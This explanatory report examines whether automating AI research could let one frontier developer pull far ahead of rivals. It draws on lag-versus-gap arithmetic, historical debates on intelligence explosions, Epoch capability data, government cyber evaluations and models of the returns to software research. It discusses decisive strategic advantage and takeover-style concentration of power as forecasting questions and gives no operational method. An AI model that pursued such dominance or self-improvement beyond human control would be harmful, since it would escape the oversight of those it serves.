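# Could automated AI research reopen a large lead at the frontier, even when rivals follow quickly?

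## What would it mean for one developer to reopen a large lead?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Through 2026, the leaders were close in capability. When one released a model that could do something new, rivals usually matched it within weeks or months, a pattern called fast following.

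These companies are also trying to hand their own research over to AI systems. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to do it. If one of them succeeds, its AI systems could build better AI systems, which could build better ones still, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. The first company to start this loop might pull away from its rivals. But the rivals might start the same loop two months later, and then it would not be obvious whether the lead had grown.

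A large lead could concentrate power, because a company far enough ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower all rivals if it chose to. A large lead could also either reduce or increase the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The leader could spend the extra time on safety, but if nobody can match its systems, there may also be nobody able to catch its mistakes.

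### What developers would automate

Most AI research consists of repeated small experiments. Someone has an idea, such as a better way to select training data. They write code to try it, run the experiment on a small model, read the results and try again. Changes that keep working at larger scale go into a big training run, which uses a great deal of computing power and produces the company's next model.

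Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff. About 800 of them look for efficiency gains within existing methods, and the other 200 look for new methods. The efficiency gains are mostly small, but they add up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the total at roughly fourfold a year for a single company, so the same computing power yields a model four times better than it would without them.

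Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of this work. In the most limited form, a model writes the code for an experiment that a person chose and will interpret. With more automation, a researcher supplies one good idea and many AI assistants test hundreds of variations on it. With full automation, AI systems replace the researchers, picking the questions, running the experiments and deciding what goes into the next model. When the essay appeared, staff at the frontier developers were already saying that models wrote most or all of their code. But the same models became unreliable in experiments lasting several days, and they often failed completely at coming up with interesting hypotheses.

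People worry most about AI fully replacing human researchers, because one company could then have far more top researchers than exist today. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research estimates that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A company whose AI could match those people could run thousands or millions of copies.

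More researchers need not mean proportionally more progress, though. In Hyperdimensional's most optimistic case, efficiency gains rise in proportion to the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers would turn a fourfold yearly gain into a fortyfold one. The essay treats this as unlikely because human researchers may already be finding most of the worthwhile gains. It also considers cases in which the yearly gain doubles to eightfold or rises by a fifth to 4.8-fold.

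Because efficiency gains multiply, those figures are easier to compare as years of progress at the old pace of fourfold a year. The 4.8-fold gain equals a little over 1.1 years, the eightfold gain 1.5 years, and the fortyfold gain about 2.7 years. Even the largest gain therefore speeds up this part of research by less than three times. Once research has sped up, a developer's lead also has to be measured in years of progress at the old pace.

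### Two ways to measure a lead

Two runners are on the same road, one minute apart. At three metres a second, the leader is 180 metres ahead. If both double their speed and stay a minute apart, the leader is 360 metres ahead, so the lead has doubled in distance but not changed in time.

An AI developer's lead can be measured in two ways, and the results can differ. Calendar lag is how many months after the leader a follower reaches the same capability. Capability gap is how far apart the two are at one moment, counted in years of progress at the pace before automation.

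The two are linked in a simple way. A follower stands today where the leader stood one lag ago, so the gap is whatever progress the leader has made since then. If the leader's pace is steady, this gives

capability gap = calendar lag × speed of progress

where a speed of 1 is the pace before automation. Take a follower three months behind. At the old pace the gap is a quarter of a year of progress. If both companies speed up tenfold and the follower stays three months behind, the gap becomes two and a half years of progress. At Amodei's fourfold a year, the first gap is worth a factor of about 1.4 in efficiency and the second a factor of 32. The follower has not slipped by a single day.

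A large lead could reopen in two ways. If all developers speed up together, the time lag between leader and followers would stay the same while the capability gap widened. If the leader speeds up and followers cannot, both would grow. In the first case, rivals would still follow as quickly as before, so the larger lead would not show up in release dates alone.

The formula gives a lead in years of research progress, but nobody knows how those years convert into power over rivals or into danger. Two and a half years might separate a good assistant from a slightly better one, or a system that can break into a rival's computers from one that can stop it.

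### The disagreement from 1965 to 2024

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop long before the companies existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (usually dated 1965, sometimes 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good assumed that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument does not include competitors, so it leaves open whether the owner of the first such machine would face any.

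Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated that open question on their blogs in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and a live debate they held in 2011. ("Foom" was their word for very fast self-improvement.) Yudkowsky pictured a small team building an AI that crosses a threshold, after which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, as in a nuclear chain reaction. He expected this to happen inside one project, and his argument depends on the premise that improvements are hard to transfer. AI systems of the time had such different designs that they could not share what they had learned, and an improvement to one program's code was of little use to another. Gains would therefore stay and compound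 where they arose.

Hanson thought the gains would spread. He argued that new technologies start out in many varieties and then settle on shared standards, and that those who share standards beat those who start from scratch on their own. He also argued that the rewards of going first have shrunk over history. The first humans displaced nearly all their competitors, but farming spread perhaps half by farmers taking territory and half by neighbours copying them, and Edinburgh, an early home of the Industrial Revolution, gained some advantage without taking over the world. He attributed this trend mainly to information becoming leakier, which makes it easier for rivals to copy, and he expected it to continue.

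Hanson also objected to the amount of growth required. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from insignificant to world-beating in a week. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Two years of secrecy looks harder in an industry where rivals catch up in months.

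In their debate, Hanson listed factors that widen the winner's margin in a technological contest, such as prior wins that help one win again, or quality that depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed factors that narrow it, such as leaks, shared standards and firms' need for each other's inputs. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several items, including recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Automated AI research would be a very clear case of recursivity, but the AI industry also has many leaks and shared standards, so some factors on the list favor a large lead and others work against it.

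Neither man's picture has aged perfectly. The frontier developers now train broadly similar neural networks, and an engineer who leaves one company can be useful at another within weeks. Transformer reported that Meta was dangling signing bonuses of $100 million in front of rivals' researchers, which would be a strange thing to do if their knowledge did not transfer. This counts heavily against Yudkowsky's barrier. On the other hand Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that one could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and feeding enormous amounts of data into one architecture is a fair description of how developers got this far. (In his defence, the data is mostly human writing, and he did insist that AI would have to inherit a great deal of human content.)

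Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, then took up the case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any transformative AI first. That version will already have brought almost as much growth and military capability. The argument depends on slightly worse versions coming first and being almost as powerful. If so, whoever reaches the next level will face rivals using AI that is nearly as good, and no one will go straight from an ordinary world to dominance.

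According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano doubted that something as small as a company could pull far enough ahead technologically to win a war handily. He agreed that a major world power could, over shorter and shorter timescales as progress accelerates. He wasn't claiming that AI will be slow, and he gave a fast takeoff (a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI) about one chance in three.

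Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in 2019 by granting that progress could be gradual and arguing that it could still produce a decisive lead. During the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to overpower everyone else. If AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that length are reasonably common in technology, and a company can hoard its ideas better than a whole economy can. The argument depends on a leader being able to keep such a lead, measured in calendar time, while everything around it accelerated.

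Kokotajlo later decided that this premise was wrong. His early 2021 self-criticism, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage), is the clearest statement in this literature of the difference between lag and gap. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a developer needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

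A company's lead can be measured as a gap in capability or as the time its rival takes to reach the leader's current level. Two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other, show the difference. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each company relies entirely on its own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries instead, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars equally and provided most of their acceleration. In a made-up example, the cars start 60 metres apart at 20 metres a second, which is a lag of three seconds. The wind takes both to 60 metres a second, and the lead car's own engine adds another 30 metres to the distance. The distance has grown by half, to 90 metres, but at the new speed that is only one and a half seconds, half the original lag.

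Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still worried, because the result depends on how much of the progress is shared. He thought that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. When a commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time, he answered "Maybe" and allowed that a better model would tie it to ideas. If it does depend on ideas, the shrinking lag in time is much less reassuring than his correction makes it seem, because the gap in ideas widens in his own example.

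In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which placed Good's loop inside existing companies. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, groups it with *AI 2027* as a high-profile scenario in which AI reaches human-level generality within a few years. This short timeline separates it from the earlier debates, in which Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about a small, unknown team. If Aschenbrenner was right about the timing, the candidates for a runaway lead are large firms with known owners, known rivals and data centres that outsiders can see.

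### What the answer depends on

Reopening a large lead depends first on whether automating research speeds it up much. Transformer cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that puts the possible speedup at two to twenty times. At the low end, a three-month lag amounts to six months of progress at the old pace, and the worry about a runaway leader mostly disappears.

If the speed-up is large, whether the gap grows depends on what followers do in the meantime. A follower who automates a little later gets the same acceleration, while one who cannot automate falls behind on both measures. Limited computing power could hold the leader back. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort would be useful but would not by itself drive enormous progress. Davidson, who takes the explosion seriously, called limited computing power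 "the strongest objection" to it. Leakage could also hold the leader back, if much of what it discovers soon becomes available to everybody. But leakage could decrease, because Davidson expects that a company will have more reason to keep its best models to itself once internal AI systems produce most of its progress.

Even if a wide gap opened, it might not last. Rivals could pool their efforts, governments could step in, and the leader may have to sell its best models to pay for its chips.

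## How closely did rivals follow the leader through 2026?

Companies tend to highlight the tests on which their own models do well, so checking the claim that rivals follow within weeks or months requires an outside record. A useful one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score for each model.

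Epoch AI builds the index by fitting a curve for each benchmark that relates a model's overall ability to its expected score. Doing well on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than doing well on an easy one. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150, so 20 points represents a little under fourteen months of progress at that period's pace. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

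### How often the top place changed

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Their median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

These figures count models, though, and a company often overtakes itself. When o1 took the top place it took it from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI actually led for 194 days in a row from September 2024. On the scores in Epoch's mid-2026 table, OpenAI also led for the whole year from June 2025 to June 2026, apart from 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenAI's best on 5 February 2026, but OpenAI released a model with a marginally higher score the same day.)

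So the lead passed between companies much less often than "17 models" suggests, but rivals kept reaching OpenAI's level soon after each release. The delays below come from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| OpenAI model | Released | ECI | First rival at about that score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
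| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 10 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), at 161.0 | 7 weeks |

Only Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 in February, and Google had released nothing better by mid-June, when OpenAI and Anthropic both stood at 161. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored 154.6, slightly below OpenAI's best score in December. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, also released in April, scored below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. OpenAI and Anthropic were weeks apart, while the other American developers were roughly four to eight months behind.

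The smallest of these differences mean very little. Epoch's confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both run from about 158 to 170. Epoch also refits the index as new results arrive, which changes old scores. In June ProPakistani reported that Epoch had Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's later table puts it 0.3 points behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in Epoch's late-May table, which would have given Google two more weeks in the lead. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would be moderately longer.

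By the autumn the order had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines its own tests into a separate Intelligence Index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first in early September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta the third-ranked developer. Anthropic still led the index in late November, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored between that and the best Chinese model's 47. Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two rankings, so the November scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

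### One hard task, finished by several developers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber test called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so within weeks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, AISI counted the two models' results among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

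In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, also finished the network. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together, and CAISI (2026) reported that it succeeded in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released American models had finished the network by then. Measured by first success, Moonshot was about three months behind Anthropic.

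That result makes Moonshot look closer to the leaders than it was. The strongest models finished the network in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate test with 41 real browser vulnerabilities, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. A follower's first success can come long before it is as reliable as the leader. The network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it is easier than breaking into a well-run company.

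### Open-weight and Chinese followers

The widest comparisons are between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models now come from China, so asking how far open models lag is nearly the same as asking how far Chinese models lag.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data, so it may well be the weaker model.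 When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

AISI instead gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs at the 32-step network, then looked for an older closed model with similar results. It concluded that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trailed by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months its internal tests had shown through most of 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from the short tasks. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag there must be more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it did fewer runs.

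Several others measured GLM-5.2, so we can see how much the estimated gap depends on the method. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American institute CAISI, put it level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the blogger yaroslavvb, used the Artificial Analysis index to find when a closed model had first reached the same score. Z.ai's own comparison was more flattering to its model.

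| Who compared, and on what | Older model at about GLM-5.2's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, its own claim | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
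| Epoch AI, ECI scores | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The table's rows support different conclusions about whether China has caught up. Z.ai's row deserves the least weight. A lag of four to seven months seems a fair reading of the others.

Kimi K3 prompted claims that the lag had collapsed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it had passed Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking of text models, and suggested that the six-to-twelve-month lead American policymakers had counted on might be gone. A week later, Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the leading American models in the joint cyber tests. Both results can be true, since general text and hacking are different skills.

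Over the longer term, the gap between Chinese and American models has been steadier than headlines suggest. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, never by less than four or more than fourteen. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months on cyber benchmarks, an estimate listed in its *Open-weight models*. Near the end of the year, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware thought that tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models could stretch the lag to nine months.

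In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the figure could still be accurate. A gap of a few percent on a benchmark can correspond to half a year of progress, depending on how quickly scores on it rise. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that for a year evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind while commentators kept describing China as catching up.

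### How released models can understate a lead

All of these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company finishes a model in January but releases it in June, and a rival finishes and releases an equal one in August, the rival appears to be two months behind when the true lag is seven. Equal delays cancel out, so the public record understates the lag only when the leader holds its models back for longer than its followers do.

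Anthropic withheld models in 2026, and CAISI tested one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, alongside released models. It was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), scoring 57 to 41, but the two were roughly level elsewhere. Mythos Preview scored 80 to GPT-5.5's 78 on a software engineering test, and 65.6 to GPT-5.5's 70.5 on a set of hacking puzzles. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* pointed out that Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, was not available for independent tests.

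Safeguards can also lower the score of a public model. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a question, evaluators must either count it as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) sent 9% of the questions in one demanding exam to Opus 4.8, so the published score partly reflects the answers of a weaker model.

Tests also hide differences between models when scores are near the maximum. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored between 95% and 100%, with the Chinese model ahead on one of the three. But on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Epoch's method reduces this problem because a benchmark that every model passes has little effect on the index, but it can't measure a difference where no hard test exists.

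PortBench is also private, which may account for part of the difference. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, and Epoch reports some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. Z.ai placed its model above Claude Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Artificial Analysis has begun holding back some test data to make this kind of tuning harder. It is less clear how much tuning distorts the overall lag. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek's V4 using nine tests, two of them held out. Epoch's index, which is mostly public benchmarks, gives about the same lag if one simply counts from when a closed model first reached V4-Pro's score.

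### Lag, gap and a change of pace

Almost all of these figures measure the lag in time. Epoch also reports the gap in index points, and in early 2026 the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the frontier. The frontier rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, 8 points is about half a year of progress, which agrees with Epoch's stricter estimate of the lag and not with the four months in its headline.

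Faster progress would widen that gap even if the lag in months stayed the same. If the frontier rose five times as fast and open-weight developers stayed six months behind, the gap would grow from 8 points to 40, twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. By Epoch's rule of thumb of five points per doubling, a 40-point lead would mean frontier models could handle tasks about 250 times as long, though nobody has checked that rule over a gap nearly that large.

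Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress sped up on three of four measures, and the trend among reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep as the earlier trend. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so other skills may not have sped up as much. Rivals still stayed within months of the leader. Their average lag on Epoch's lenient test rose from three months to four, but this comparison is loose because the three-month figure covers years both before and after reasoning models arrived.

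That is fairly good evidence that rivals can keep following quickly when AI progress speeds up in general, but it is weaker evidence about automated AI research. People led the work behind the record, and rivals can adopt a new way of training models. If a leader's best researcher were its own unreleased model, rivals would have no equivalent until they built a model as good. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates how much the record depends on learning from the leader. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind now, and thirteen to fourteen if they could not follow American work.

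## How could automated research widen a lead of a few months?

With automated research, a developer's best model would also do its research. Any improvement to the model would speed up the search for the next improvement, so a lead of a few months could compound.

### The feedback loop

A developer that fully automates its research already has enough chips to run many AI researchers, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expect the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

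The copies would look for better software, meaning everything except chips that makes an AI system better: the training method, the data, the model's design and the code that lets it use tools. Better software lets the same chips run more copies and makes each copy more capable. The larger, more capable workforce then finds the next improvement sooner. None of these steps has to wait for new chips. If progress keeps accelerating this way on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

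The first automated researchers might take a lot of computing power to run. If a system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the computing power needed would fall as the software improved.

A feedback loop like this does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that older technologies had feedback loops too, since better computer chips power the tools engineers use to design chips. For progress to accelerate, each round of improvement has to come faster than the one before.

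### How quickly improvements get harder to find

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show what decides whether automated research speeds up or slows down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest discoveries are gone by then, so the second doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows down, which they call a fizzle.

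Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third takes a little over a month, and the doublings keep getting shorter. In theory, progress becomes infinite eight months after the start. In reality, physical limits would eventually slow it down, but nobody knows how far away they are.

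The returns to software research, written r, measure this difference. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

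Software progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times better in ten months. Eth and Davidson think leading systems now improve by roughly that much in a year, including the gains from growth in chips. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days instead.

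### The evidence for r

No company has fully automated its research, so nobody can yet measure r directly under full automation. Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the work, by comparing how quickly software improved with how quickly research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates. Epoch AI made all of them except the last, which is Eth and Davidson's own.

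| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning to play Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these are above 1, but none concerns the large language models that would do the research. Image recognition has the best data, and its range includes values below 1. The last row deserves the least weight. It compares a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms with 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Eth and Davidson recommend taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

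They think the true figure for AI could be higher than the one for image recognition, which leaves out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training run. Their best guess was 1 to 4. But researchers in those fields had more computing power every year, which may account for some of their progress. The guess for fixed hardware was therefore lower, between 0.5 and 2.

Davidson worked through the adjustments again with Thomas Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starting from the image recognition figure and changing it one step at a time.

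| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, cost of training | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments first raise r almost threefold and then lower it by more than threefold, and each depends on judgement. In the second step, Davidson and Houlden assume that halving the cost of training is worth two doublings of the number of copies. They cite estimates of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and changing nothing else would make the final r almost exactly 1, the dividing line between progress slowing down and speeding up. They treat any r from 0.4 to 3.6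 as possible.

There is also a problem with counting a better AI model as more copies of a worse one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. It objects that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of weaker researchers can replace a strong one, a leader with a better AI researcher would have an advantage that rivals couldn't make up by running more copies of a worse one. A lead in capability would then be more valuable, and a lead in efficiency less valuable, than these estimates of r suggest.

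Newer evidence about past progress supports both higher and lower estimates of r. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, compared with threefold in earlier work. Faster progress from the same research effort means a higher r. If research effort has been tripling every year, r would be 1 under the old estimate and about 2.1 under the new one.

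But some of that progress may have come from larger training runs. Ho cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one about 30 times larger. So what looks like a steady stream of new software inventions can really be the result of scaling up a few old ones. AI researchers with no extra chips wouldn't get those gains, however many of them there were. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, but he still gave about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

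### Before AI does all the research

Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research workforce. While people still do part of the work, better software adds less to that workforce, so the feedback loop is weaker and an r slightly above 1 isn't enough to keep progress accelerating on its own.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, at this stage, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point gain in capability on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, raises research effort by at least 15%. The estimate assumes that r is 1. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

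Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual effect. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, or about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the real effect is probably smaller, but they also think it has been growing as models improve.

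Their conclusion depends heavily on r, which changes with a single uncertain estimate of past progress. With Ho's estimate of tenfold yearly progress and the same growth in effort, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, so the generous 9% figure would be enough.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulated how far the loop could go if a developer replaced each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the developer 900 times as much research labour on a fixed stock of chips. The result depends mostly on three parameters.

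The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The speed-up is much smaller than 900 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and all need computing power for experiments. Several other methods, including surveys of human AI researchers, gave 10 to 28 times, so the median is fairly cautious.

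The value of r, with a median of 1.2, then determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The last of the three numbers is how much software can improve before it reaches its limit. They put this at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. This is the shakiest number because it rests on two guesses. One is that the first automated researchers would need 100 to a million times as much computation to learn as a person does, and the other is how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

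They ran the simulation many times with different values and got these probabilities:

| Progress, counted at the old pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and chips have each supplied half of recent progress, so three years of progress from software alone would take six years of software progress at the recent pace. They have little confidence in the exact figures, but they conclude that progress could easily be more than three times as fast for a year and won't be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

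Training a new model can take months, which might hold the loop back. Eth and Davidson answer that a developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, the developer could train in a third of the time and still put the equivalent of ten times as much computing power into the model. Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, and the probabilities barely changed.

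Neither simulation includes a second developer, but the earlier formula (capability gap = calendar lag × speed of progress) gives the effect on a lead. If a developer makes three years of progress in one year and its rival stays three months behind, the gap becomes nine months of progress.

### Two developers on the same curve

That formula assumes a steady pace. If progress accelerates, the gap keeps growing for as long as the acceleration lasts, and the definition of r is enough to show why. Call the level of software S and the total research effort so far E. Software grows in line with E to the power r, so E grows in line with S to the power 1/r. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to S. Dividing the new effort by the total gives the rate at which effort grows, and software grows at a rate proportional to that:

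growth rate of software ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

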